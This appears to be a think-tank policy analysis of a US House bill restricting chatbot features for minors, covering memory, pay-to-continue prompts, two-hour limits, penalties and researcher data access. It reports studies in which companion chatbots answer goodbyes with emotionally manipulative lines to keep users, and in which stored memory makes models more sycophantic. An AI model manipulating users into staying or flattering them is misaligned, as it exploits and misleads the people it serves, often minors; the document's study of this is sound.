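The phrase "storing and using" suggests that the rule applies only if a company does both. A saved name therefore counts if the chatbot uses it in a later chat. A list of old chats that the user can reopen is only storage, so it is probably allowed. The rule is less clear if a minor reopens Monday's chat on Thursday and continues it, because the model then processes all her earlier messages again. The company could argue that this is still the same conversation. A companion app could even keep one endless chat with each user, leaving no "previous" conversation to draw on, though it might then run into the bill's two-hour limit.

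A tutor's record of mistakes is a harder case, because the bill does not define "personal information". A note that a pupil mixes up the French past tenses is linked to her account, so privacy laws would usually treat it as personal. If the features listed in the bill always count as addictive, the tutor is not allowed to use the note. If they count only when the company had a forbidden purpose, the company can argue that it keeps the record in order to teach. It could also avoid the question by setting exercises outside the chat and storing the scores, which don't come from a conversation.

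The same wording also leaves out facts from a sign-up form, a settings page or a connected email account, because they don't come from previous conversations. The memory example would not cover a chatbot that greets a boy by the name he typed into a form and asks about the football match mentioned in his email. The bill's general definition still might, if the company did this to build a relationship with him.

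To be safe, a company would have to switch off saved facts, summaries and the retrieval of old passages for every minor. ChatGPT already has most of what this requires. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can turn memory off, which stops ChatGPT from saving or using memories, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. Memory is on by default except in some regions, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. The teenager cannot override the parent's choice while the accounts are linked, but can unlink them at any time, and OpenAI then notifies the parent. Under the bill, OpenAI would have to turn memory off for every minor.

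Turning off ChatGPT's memory leaves old chats in place, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. If a user did this on her eighteenth birthday, the chatbot could draw on years of what she had confided as a teenager. The bill would allow this because she would no longer be a minor.

### Attachment and self-disclosure

Trials with adults have found that memory has little effect on how people feel about a chatbot. In a four-week British trial, Kirk and colleagues gave about half of the participants a version with memory. Another model summarised each day's conversation, and the program added the summaries to later prompts. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, people who had this version gave an average score of 84 out of 100, and the rest gave 33. But memory did not make the chatbot more engaging or likeable, and it had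 no effect on emotional or social health. On a 100-point scale from seeing the chatbot as a tool to seeing it as a friend, memory moved people about 3 points towards friend, while a warm manner moved them 14.

Warmth even gave the impression of memory. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one.

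*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial focused on personalisation. For 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, 992 adults talked to a chatbot about their relationships. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions in one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire in another, and no personal information in the third. People felt closer to the chatbot over the five days, at about the same rate in every group. Average closeness ratings were 4.18 with memory and 4.16 with no personal information. Google offers personalisation in its own chatbot and so has an interest in reassuring results, but the researchers had registered their main tests in advance.

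Participants found the questionnaire version at least as personal as the one with memory, so a company could probably use a sign-up form to recreate much of what the bill's memory clause would take away.

The results on self-disclosure are mixed. People with the memory version did not report revealing more. But when the researchers counted disclosures in the chat logs, the number rose by about 0.25 per session with memory and 0.16 without. If that difference is real, it is somewhat worrying, because people were disclosing more without noticing. But it could be chance, since the count was one of many exploratory analyses and the difference in average counts (3.34 against 3.04) fell just short of statistical significance. By contrast, people who had used the memory version were slightly less inclined to think it acceptable to seek advice or care from chatbots, though this result was also exploratory.

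People can also be more comfortable with a chatbot that forgets. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that presented itself as a stranger who would forget the conversation with one that posed as a companion who would remember it. Participants talked about facts on one day and feelings on another. Those who began with feelings were more comfortable confiding in the stranger, while those who began with facts enjoyed the companion more and had a stronger desire to continue.

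That desire to continue is the result in these experiments most relevant to the bill's concern with keeping users. The two large trials fixed the length of each session, so they could not show whether memory makes people spend more time with a chatbot. They also lasted a month at most, too short to show effects that build over years. A user who had confided in a chatbot for two years would have to start again with one that knew nothing about her if she changed apps. This could stop her from switching even if memory had not made her fonder of the chatbot.

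### Flattery

There is better evidence that memory makes chatbots more agreeable. The students in Jain and colleagues' study used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then gave several models a profile drawn from each student's conversations, and the models answered requests for advice like those on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model judged whether each answer found any fault with the person asking.

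With the profile, overly agreeable answers increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Gemini and Llama also became more agreeable after invented conversations that had nothing to do with the student, so memory of the user does not fully explain the effect.

The way a company builds memory seems to affect how sycophantic its chatbot is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems and found more sycophancy than when models reread the old chats. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories. One plausible reason is that a short note keeps the user's opinion but drops the doubts that surrounded it. *PersistBench* (2026) describes a related failure in which stored notes describe the user as an expert and the model then defers to a clearly wrong view.

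For a teenager, this could mean that a chatbot with weeks of complaints about her father in its notes wrongly takes her side in their next argument. This is a real harm, but it comes more from bad advice than from addiction. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests that developers can reduce it without removing memory. Companies have since replaced all of these models.

### Lessons and warning signs

Memory lets a chatbot continue from earlier conversations. A pupil learning Spanish benefits if her chatbot tutor knows which verbs she keeps getting wrong and what they covered last week. Without memory, she would have to paste in her notes or reopen an old chat, which is a minor inconvenience. It is less clear how much more she learns with memory. OpenAI's tests of its new system measure whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps up to date, but a chatbot could do all of that without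 teaching her any more Spanish.

The safety case for memory is more serious, because some crises show only across several conversations. A boy might write on Monday that he can't see the point of anything, then on Thursday, in a new chat, ask a question about medicines that looks like homework. A chatbot without memory would have only Thursday's question as context.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one solution, in which a specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses the notes only when they bear on a serious safety concern, and turning memory off does not stop this use. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, separately from personal memory. In the company's own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm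 and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI designed the test conversations to be difficult, so the gain for real users may be quite different.

A note that a boy has talked about suicide is personal information from a previous conversation. On the strict reading of the list, the bill would forbid ChatGPT to use it, but on the conditional reading ChatGPT could use it because the note's purpose is to protect him. The task force's duty to advise companies on spotting unhealthy attachment supports the conditional reading, since a company would struggle to spot such attachment by looking at one conversation at a time.

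Even under the strict reading, a company could probably have a separate system check old chats and alert a human reviewer, who could then contact a parent. OpenAI already notifies parents with linked accounts in some such cases. But the chatbot itself would have no access to Monday's conversation when it answered the boy's question on Thursday.

A company can use a chatbot's record of past conversations to build intimacy with the user or to make the chatbot more cautious. OpenAI's safety notes show that a company can keep the information needed for caution without also keeping the names of a boy's friends and pets.

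### A parent's choice or a time limit

On 5 August 2026, nine days after Balint introduced her bill, the Senate Commerce Committee considered a milder restriction. Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would limit how long companies could keep and use memories from children's conversations. According to Liu's *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026), Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, argued during debate on an amendment that parents should be able to choose a longer period. He said lasting memory could make chatbots more useful for activities such as learning a language. Maria Cantwell of Washington State, the committee's senior Democrat, responded that unlimited memory posed risks to children. The committee approved the bill unanimously that day, according to *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His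 Youth AI Privacy Act* (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

Cruz's proposal would hurt learners much less than a ban, but how well it protects children depends heavily on the default. If memory stays on until a parent objects, children with inattentive parents get no protection, and some of them may be the most likely to confide in a chatbot. Keeping memory off until a parent agrees would give those children some protection while still letting families turn it on for a Spanish tutor.

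A parent who lets a chatbot remember conversations about Spanish should not have to let it remember everything else. A law could let parents allow memory for one subject only. This is technically possible, since OpenAI already offers some users a "project-only" memory that keeps a project's chats separate from all others.

A time limit on memory would be hard to apply. Suppose a girl mentions in January that her dog has died, and the chatbot asks in February how she is coping. The February chat also contains the fact, so a 30-day limit would restart unless the law counted from the first mention. If it did, the company would have to track when each fact first appeared in a summary that its software keeps rewriting. A short limit would also be awkward for a pupil who uses the chatbot for a year-long course.

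A one-month limit would still allow roughly the kind of memory that the British trial tested and found to have little effect on adults. It would rule out longer memory, which nobody has tested in this way and to which Cantwell's worry applies most strongly. A limit could be fairly harmless for OpenAI's safety notes, which are already temporary, if it were long enough for a crisis to become apparent.

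Current evidence suggests that turning memory off by default, letting parents permit it for particular subjects, and exempting short-lived safety notes would probably address most of the concern with fewer drawbacks than a ban. These measures would do the least to protect a lonely child whose parent taps "allow" on a companion app without reading what it means.

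## Pay-to-continue prompts and the two-hour limit on conversations

Two of the six examples in the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives concern how long a user stays in a conversation. One is "requiring additional engagement or pay to continue a conversation". The other is "maintaining a conversation for longer than two hours", so a company would have to interrupt conversations that reach that limit.

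### How chatbots charge for more

Every reply uses the company's computing power, so free users often get a limited number. Under a message cap, the chatbot stops answering once a user has sent a set number of messages in some period, such as a day. It starts again when the period ends, and the app typically offers a paid plan with a higher cap. With a locked reply, the app shows that a character has answered but hides the text until the user pays. Other apps charge for messages in coins, a virtual currency. Users buy coins or earn them by watching adverts, logging in every day or inviting friends. The drafters probably meant these ways of earning coins by "additional engagement". Coins also make it harder for a 13-year-old to work out what a message costs in dollars.

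Companion apps earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). Of the six popular apps examined in the paper, five sold premium extras and three showed adverts. All these sources of revenue give a company a reason to keep people in the app, but few of the extras are required to continue a conversation. Character.AI, for example, is mostly free. Its subscription adds chat styles and faster responses but isn't needed to use the platform, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education website. The bill's pay-to-continue example would therefore not cover that subscription.

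The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) makes the broader complaint that some companies encourage minors to spend money inside chatbots. Balint's example covers only payments a minor has to make to continue, so it would not cover a boy who spends $50 on virtual gifts for his companion.

### Free-tier limits

A 16-year-old might be revising physics with a free chatbot when, after 30 messages, the app tells him that he has reached his limit and can either upgrade or come back at eight o'clock. He shuts his laptop and goes outside. On the strict reading of the list, under which a listed feature always counts, the company has used an addictive design feature on him, although it would have complied if it had let him continue for another hour for free.

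The conditional reading avoids this result, because the purpose of a cap that rations computing power is not to keep anyone talking. The upgrade offer is harder to defend, because it invites him to continue. If the company's emails showed that it had set the cap at 30 messages because pupils were too absorbed to stop by then, the Attorney General would have a good case.

A company could also argue that it isn't "requiring" the boy to pay, since he can wait until eight and continue for free. That is a reasonable argument for a physics tutor, but it would work equally well for a companion app that locks a reply for 12 hours just as a character is about to say whether she loves the user. Unlike an ordinary cap, which counts messages regardless of their content, the app's lock is timed for the moment when the user most wants an answer. A rule against such timing would have been closer to the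 bill's purpose.

A cautious company could tell minors about the limit without offering an upgrade. It could also let them finish the current conversation and charge only for starting another, since the bill refers to paying to continue "a conversation". The summary from Rep. Becca Balint's office uses the phrase "continue conversing", which would also cover new chats, but the bill's text takes precedence over the summary.

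Neither approach helps a boy who reaches the cap while he is talking about suicide. The bill would stop the company from charging him for the next reply, but the company could still leave him without one. It could show him a crisis line's number instead.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

An app can also try to keep users without charging them, and it can detect from a goodbye when a user is about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond to these farewells. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and more than half did among some of the longest conversations.

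The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user on six apps. It exchanged four messages with a character and said something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 responses from each app, 1,200 in all, and two of them judged whether each was emotionally manipulative. The shares differed widely:

| App | Manipulative responses to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
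| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The usually quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other characters claimed to need the user, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In about 13% of the manipulative responses, the character acted as if it could physically stop the user from leaving.

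De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these lines work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 further messages on average. Those told that the companion wanted to say one more thing before they went stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 further messages. The other tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

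People stayed because the "one more thing" line made them curious or because the pushier lines made them angry enough to argue, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative line, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite. One participant, whose companion had just "grabbed" them by the arm, suggested talking again after eight that evening.

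In a further experiment, the curiosity line worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. Another group of adults read the lines and said how they would react. They were more inclined to quit the app and warn others after the clingy and controlling lines than after a neutral farewell, but not after the curiosity line. Companies may therefore drop the crudest tactics under pressure from unhappy customers but keep the most effective one.

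An extra 82 seconds does little harm in itself. The participants were adults in a single paid session, so the study cannot show whether a teenager who hears such a line every night stays up later or learns to ignore it. De Freitas and colleagues name adolescents as a priority for future research.

The pay-or-engage example probably doesn't cover these goodbyes. A character that begs a girl to stay doesn't require anything of her, since she can close the app. The general definition fits better, because a line that a company wrote to keep users from leaving plainly serves to prolong use. But the researchers could not tell whether developers had asked for this behaviour or it had emerged in training. A model trained on romantic fiction might well produce "Please don't leave" without being instructed to.

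For a companion app, the Attorney General could avoid that difficulty by relying on a different purpose. A company that built a character to be someone's girlfriend designed it to engage in an emotional relationship, regardless of where the begging came from. The case against a general assistant that behaved this way would be weaker. Either way, an investigator could easily repeat the researchers' test, and a company that saw a high rate and left it unchanged would find it hard to call the behaviour an accident.

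### What counts as a conversation

The bill does not define "conversation", so it is unclear whether the two-hour limit applies to one saved chat that the user can reopen, a period of more or less continuous use, or the user's total for a day.

Suppose a 15-year-old opens a chat at 5:00 pm and works on a history essay until 5:50. She has dinner, reopens the same chat at 6:40 and finishes the essay at 7:30. At 9:00 she starts a new chat about a quarrel with a friend and talks until 9:45.

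| What the limit measures | Her time | Over two hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Thread, from first message to last | 2 h 30 min | Yes |
| Thread, without the dinner break | 1 h 40 min | No |
| Longest sitting | 50 min | No |
| Day's total | 2 h 25 min | Yes |

If she had instead talked without a break from 9:00 to 11:30 but opened a new chat at 10:30, she would have gone over the limit for a sitting but not for a thread.

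"Conversation" most naturally means a single sitting. Few people would call the girl's whole evening one conversation, so the text is hard to read as a limit on the day's total. Counting a thread from first message to last gives absurd results, because a chat that she reopened in the spring would have lasted for months. It would also count three hours for a 17-year-old who gives a coding tool a long task at four o'clock, goes to football practice and reads the result at seven.

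A limit on sittings needs a rule for how long a pause must be to end one, and the bill has none. If ten minutes is enough, a minor could talk all night by taking ten-minute breaks. If it takes an hour, a minor who talks from 5:00 to 7:30 with a shorter break for dinner has had a single sitting of two and a half hours, which is over the two-hour limit.

The bill also doesn't set a waiting period. If the limit applies to threads, a minor can open a new chat as soon as the old one closes. The bill's restriction on memory would make this less attractive, since the new chat could not draw on the old one. If the limit applies to sittings, opening a new chat doesn't reset it, and she has to stop for however long a court thinks is enough.

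To be safe, a company could limit minors to two hours a day in total and close each thread two hours after it began. On the conditional reading, it might not need a limit at all if it had not designed the chatbot to prolong conversations. That might exempt a tutoring chatbot that helps a pupil for three hours the night before an exam, because it is designed to teach.

### Safeguards in long conversations

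The best safety argument for a limit is that chatbots can become less safe as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged this in August 2025, on the day Adam Raine's parents sued it. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that broke its safety rules many messages later, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) reports that in tests with Stanford, the chatbots also did much worse in long conversations about mental health than in brief ones.

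OpenAI has since reported some progress, estimating in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, it announced that safe responses in long conversations had improved by a further 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. The two announcements must use different tests, since a score of 95% cannot rise by half. If the 50% refers to the share of safe responses, that share was at most two-thirds before the update, so the newer test was much harder or the older one too easy.

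Independent researchers have also found that language models were less reliable at spotting suicidal thoughts the later in a conversation those thoughts appeared. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted statements expressing suicidal thoughts into real therapy transcripts, at points up to 200 turns in (a turn is one message and its reply).

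But length is only part of the problem. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) kept length constant. They wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday matters, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version the user mentioned all five in the last message, and in the other she mentioned them in passing, one at a time. Mental health support workers set the requirements for a good final reply and almost never lowered them when the signs were scattered.

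GPT-5.5 met the standard in 59% of conversations when the signs came together and in 3% when they were spread out. Three other models also fell to between 3% and 6%, while Claude Opus 5 fell only from 97% to 87%. Peart and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions and safety filters that companies add to their apps, so the apps may do better. Still, 21 short messages can fit into half an hour, so a two-hour limit would not prevent a failure that happens this early.

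Companion apps can become harmful just as quickly. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play people in a suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model counted harmful behaviours, such as endorsing the user's hopeless beliefs or offering the chatbot as a substitute for professional care. Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 per conversation. Four general-purpose models averaged 5.0, ranging from 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 12.0 for Grok 4.3. A limit that takes effect after two hours would prevent almost none of these behaviours.

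A limit on each thread would best address the weakening of safeguards, because a new chat clears the long history that seems to cause it. But a new chat also clears any warning signs. In the scattered version of Peart and colleagues' test, the models had access to all five signs. If the program had started a new chat halfway through, they would have had access only to the later ones.

A limit on each sitting or on total daily use makes more sense as a way to protect sleep, homework and time with friends. Only a daily total would restrain a teenager who has six separate one-hour conversations. The case for either limit is weaker than it looks. The adults who used a chatbot most in the MIT and OpenAI trial fared worse, but they chose how much to use it, so heavy use may not have caused the worse outcomes.

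The number of minors a limit would affect depends on how long their conversations usually last, which companies can work out from their logs. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT suggests a break during "very long sessions", but its two 2025 posts don't give the length that triggers the suggestion or the share of sessions that reach it.

### Why two hours

The bill includes no reason for the two-hour limit. The drafters may have taken the figure from Character.AI, which announced a limit of two hours a day for minors on 29 October 2025. The company told Fortune (2025) that it would lower the limit over the following weeks, before closing open-ended chats to minors in late November. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, also describes it as a daily limit. If the drafters did borrow the figure, they applied it to each conversation instead of the whole day, which makes the limit much looser.

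Character.AI's experience is a poor test of a two-hour limit. The cap was meant to wind down the chats. It lasted less than four weeks before they closed, and was due to be lowered during that time. Even if teenagers used the app less that November, nobody could tell whether the cap was the reason or whether they used it less because they knew they would soon lose their characters.

The company's reasons for closing the chats don't support a time limit either, because they apply to open-ended chat of any length. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said it had received questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". SiliconANGLE also reported that the closure affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users.

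Other lawmakers have chosen reminders instead of a cut-off. A 2025 version of California's companion chatbot bill required a reminder at least every three hours, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, and draft Chinese rules from December 2025 proposed one after two hours of continuous use. A reminder does less to stop a determined teenager, but it also does less harm if the time limit is poorly chosen.

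The safety tests above measure conversations in turns, so they don't establish two hours as the right limit. The same number of turns might take a fast typist 40 minutes and someone else all evening. To justify the figure, researchers would have to test whether minors whose conversations are limited to two hours sleep better or get safer answers than those limited to one hour or four.

ITIF would let parents set the limit, as the CHATBOT Act from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz would allow. That would suit families in which two hours is too much for an 11-year-old and too little for a 17-year-old who is learning to program. Much would depend on the default, as with memory, because a limit that applied until a parent changed it would protect more children than an optional control or a fixed cut-off that restarts with every new chat.

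## Penalties, research grants and access to company data

If a company let minors chat past the two-hour limit, or left any other banned feature switched on for them, the Attorney General would have to impose a civil penalty of $5,000 for each violation. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court for an injunction ordering the company to stop. The total penalty would depend almost entirely on what counts as one violation. For a service with a million young users, the penalty under the bill's text could differ from the penalty under its sponsor's summary by a factor of a million.

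### Who could enforce the ban

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, only the Attorney General, who heads the Department of Justice, could enforce the ban. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, could not, although two FTC officials would sit on the task force. States could still sue chatbot companies under their own laws, as several did in 2026, and the FTC could still use its general power against unfair and deceptive business practices.

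The bill also doesn't create a private right of action, which would let families sue over a breach. Courts used to find such rights fairly readily in laws that didn't mention them, but the Supreme Court now rarely does. On 11 June 2026 it refused, six to three, to find one in an investment law that told courts what to do when "any party" wanted to cancel a contract, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds That Section 47(b) of the Investment Company Act* (2026). Balint's bill doesn't mention private lawsuits. Parents could still sue under state law, as the Raines did, and in many states they could use a company's breach of the federal ban as evidence of negligence, which a company might fear more than the penalty.

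Only the Attorney General can enforce the bill, so much depends on how interested that person is in doing so. Under the bill, the Attorney General "shall" assess penalties, but courts almost never order the government to bring a case. President Trump will choose who holds the post until January 2029.

It is also unclear how the Attorney General would collect the money. The word "assess" suggests that the Department of Justice could demand payment without first going to court. But in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud in its own hearings, because the Seventh Amendment gives the accused a right to a jury. In June 2026 the Court let the Federal Communications Commission go on issuing penalties, because a telephone company doesn't have to pay until the government has proved its case from scratch before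 a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that Congress could copy this arrangement in other laws.

Balint's bill doesn't mention a hearing, a chance to respond or a trial. The government might argue that it doesn't need a jury, because the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies enforce entirely new legal duties without one, and rules about features such as typing bubbles have no eighteenth-century equivalent. In *Jarkesy*, however, the Court treated the type of remedy as the most important factor, and a penalty meant to punish supports the case for a jury. A court would probably uphold the clause by reading the assessment as a demand that isn't binding until the government wins a lawsuit. The company could then ignore the demand until it was sued. If only $5,000 were at stake, the government might never sue, because a trial would cost more.

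### One violation or a million

The bill sets a flat penalty of $5,000, which nobody could reduce for a small company or an honest mistake. Breaches that concern "the same event or transaction, or a related series of events or transactions" count as one violation. The summary from the Office of Rep. Becca Balint gives the penalty as "up to $5,000 per youth impacted", but neither "up to" nor "per youth" is in the bill's penalty clause.

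Suppose a service has one million minors among its users and offers them all six of the listed features:

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each minor | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |
| Each listed feature | 6 | $30,000 |
| The whole service | 1 | $5,000 |

The last row fits the text best because the company built one product and offered it to every minor in the same way. That looks like a clear case of a related series of events.

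The best argument for the first row is that the bill forbids making the chatbot available to "youth" and defines a youth as "an individual", so each minor could be a separate breach. The clause about related events would then only stop the Attorney General from charging separately for each of the 40 evenings on which the same girl logged in. That reading would make the text consistent with the summary. But the drafters could have written "with respect to the same youth", much as they wrote in section 5 that all refusals "with respect to a single research project" count as one violation.

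Counting a separate violation for each minor would be harsh on careful companies. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 100,000 minors, the 3,300 who passed Yoti's face check as adults would cost the company $16.5 million. At the other extreme, a single $5,000 penalty is about what a companion app earns in a year from 42 subscribers who pay $10 a month.

### How courts have counted

Federal product safety law uses a similar phrase to cap the total penalty. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties*, each dangerous product is a separate offence, but the total penalty for "any related series of violations" cannot exceed $15 million. The vehicle safety law reproduced by FindLaw follows the same pattern, with a cap of $105 million. Balint's bill instead counts a whole series as one violation, so a company can owe at most $5,000 for it.

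In 2004, a federal appeals court decided how to count violations of the product safety law in *United States of America v. Mirama Enterprises, Inc*, reproduced on FindLaw. The company had sold between 30,000 and 40,000 juicers and didn't tell the regulator that 23 customers had complained of theirs failing, some by exploding. It argued that it had committed one violation, because it sold one model, or 23 at most. The court counted every juicer as a violation, because the law referred to "each consumer product involved" and because a cap on penalties would be pointless if one model could only produce one violation. Neither reason would help the Attorney General against a chatbot company, because Balint's penalty clause has no phrase like "each youth involved" and no cap.

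A related series can also last for years. In *United States of America v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2017), a federal court in Wisconsin considered the case of a company that had sold about 159,000 coffeemakers. The company received some 1,600 reports of broken carafe handles between November 2008 and April 2012, when it informed the regulator. It accepted that its late reporting was one series and that its sales after the recall were another. By the same logic, three years of showing typing bubbles would be one violation under Balint's bill. Keeping teenagers' selfies too long after age checks might be a second, which would bring the total penalty to $10,000.

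The Supreme Court chose the smaller count in *Bittner v. United States* (2023), which concerned a man who failed to report his foreign bank accounts on time. The tax authorities wanted $10,000 for each of 272 accounts, or $2.72 million. The Court voted five to four to count only the five late annual reports, which cut the maximum penalty to $50,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against IRS on Foreign Account Reporting Penalties* (2023) explains that one reason was that Congress had mentioned accounts in neighbouring provisions but not in this one. A chatbot company could make the same argument by comparing section 6 with section 5. Justice Gorsuch added that courts should read penalty laws strictly against the government, but only one other justice joined that part of his opinion.

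New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta is an example of counting violations per teenager. The state's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. Quartz reported that the state asked for roughly $2 billion, based on 208,000 teenagers who used Meta's platforms each month. That is about the maximum penalty for two violations per teenager. The jury found 37,500 violations on each of two claims, according to MLex, which led to a $375 million penalty. One juror, Linda Payton, told Newsday that the jury had compromised on how many teenagers Meta's platforms had affected. New Mexico's penalty clause has no rule that merges related events, so the verdict is a better guide to the penalties described in Balint's summary than to those in her bill.

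A court would therefore probably order a service with a million minors to pay $5,000 or a small multiple of that. Congress could prevent such a small penalty by counting each minor as a separate violation and adding a cap, as it did for juicers.

The injunction is a stronger remedy. A company that disobeys one is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it every day until it complies, without any $5,000 limit. The coffeemaker company had to pay $1,936,675 of a possible $30.3 million, Keller and Heckman reported, but the judge also ordered it to set up a compliance programme. In the Meta case, a later ruling imposed five years of court-supervised changes, including time limits for minors and an end to overnight push notifications, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). Meta's shares were up 5% in the hours after the $375 million verdict,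 so an order to change the product may be the only part of Balint's ban that would matter to a company of that size.

### What the grants would pay for

The bill authorizes $3 million for research and $5 million for outreach "for fiscal years 2027 through 2032", without the usual "for each of", so these appear to be totals for all six years. Research funding would then average $500,000 a year, which might pay for one long study of teenagers or a few small ones. The Secretary of Health and Human Services would choose the projects, but the bill does not require the Secretary to favour trials that last longer than a month or that test one feature at a time, which the field lacks most.

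Charities and community organisations would use the $5 million in outreach money to train parents and teachers. The United States has more than three million schoolteachers, so this comes to less than $2 per teacher, even if none of it is spent on parents. The organisations would reach more people with the money if they produced good online material that schools everywhere could use.

The trainers would have to explain the signs of "addiction to use of an AI chatbot" before the research had established what they are. They could still give sensible general advice, such as asking a child who has stopped seeing friends what he gets from the chatbot.

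### Access to company data

A university with one of the research grants could ask any covered entity for data "necessary and relevant" to its project, and the company would have to provide access. This may be the most valuable part of the bill for researchers, because companies hold evidence that outsiders can't easily reproduce, such as Meta's A/B tests of its AI characters. If a company has run similar tests of memory or avatars on minors, researchers could learn more from the results than from another survey.

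A company that refused could face a penalty of up to $10 million for each research project. That is 2,000 times the penalty for breaking the ban and more than three times the whole research budget. On the more natural reading of the bill, a company would risk a far larger penalty for withholding its records on typing bubbles than for showing the bubbles to a million children. If courts counted each minor separately, the penalty for breaking the ban would reach $10 million at 2,000 minors. The Attorney General could also seek much less than the maximum from a start-up that withheld its records.

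Nobody would decide whether a request was necessary and relevant before the company had to comply. The bill sets no deadline and makes no exception for trade secrets. If a university asked for every chat since 2022, the company could try to negotiate, or refuse and defend itself in court with $10 million at stake. Having someone review requests first, as in Europe, would help both sides, because a university may not want to spend its grant on a legal dispute either.

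Companies would not have to keep any data for researchers. A company that deletes chats after 30 days would have little to share, even if many minors used its product. Companies would also have to delete age-check data within 24 hours, which could leave them unsure which old chats came from minors.

### Why chat logs are hard to anonymize

A company must remove "any identifiable information" before it provides access. This is manageable for a table of log-in times but close to impossible for chat logs, because the identifying details are scattered through what people write. Software can delete a girl's name, phone number and school. It is less likely to remove mentions that she plays the bassoon, that her mother coaches the town's hockey team and that her brother was in the local paper after a car crash, which together would identify her to any classmate.

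In 2006, AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people for research, after replacing each name with a number. Within days, New York Times reporters had traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly from her searches about her town and people with her surname.

Language models have since made this kind of detective work much easier. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer their location, income, sex and other attributes. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, and it could still infer many attributes after commercial software had anonymized the text. These guesses don't identify anyone by name, but a few correct ones greatly narrow the search.

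A closer parallel is a set of interviews that Anthropic's chatbot conducted with professionals about their work. Anthropic published the transcripts in December 2025 with identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li used language models with web search to link 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to particular publications, and so to their authors. Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish their work. A 15-year-old has no publications, but she may have a public social media account, and she has probably told a chatbot more about herself than the scientists told Anthropic's.

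Removing more detail from the chats would better protect the user's privacy but could ruin the research. To study dependence, researchers need months of one person's chats in chronological order, and each additional month reveals more about that person. If the company removed every mention of friends and family, researchers could not tell whether the chatbot was replacing those relationships.

A better solution is to control who can see the logs and what they can take away. The bill requires "access", which companies could provide without handing over copies. A company could let researchers analyse chats inside a secure system and export only totals, such as how often minors returned after a companion chatbot sent messages begging them to stay. But the bill doesn't require such a system, only that the university show it can store data safely. It also doesn't forbid researchers from trying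 to identify people, and neither minors nor their parents could opt out.

### Comparison with the EU's scheme

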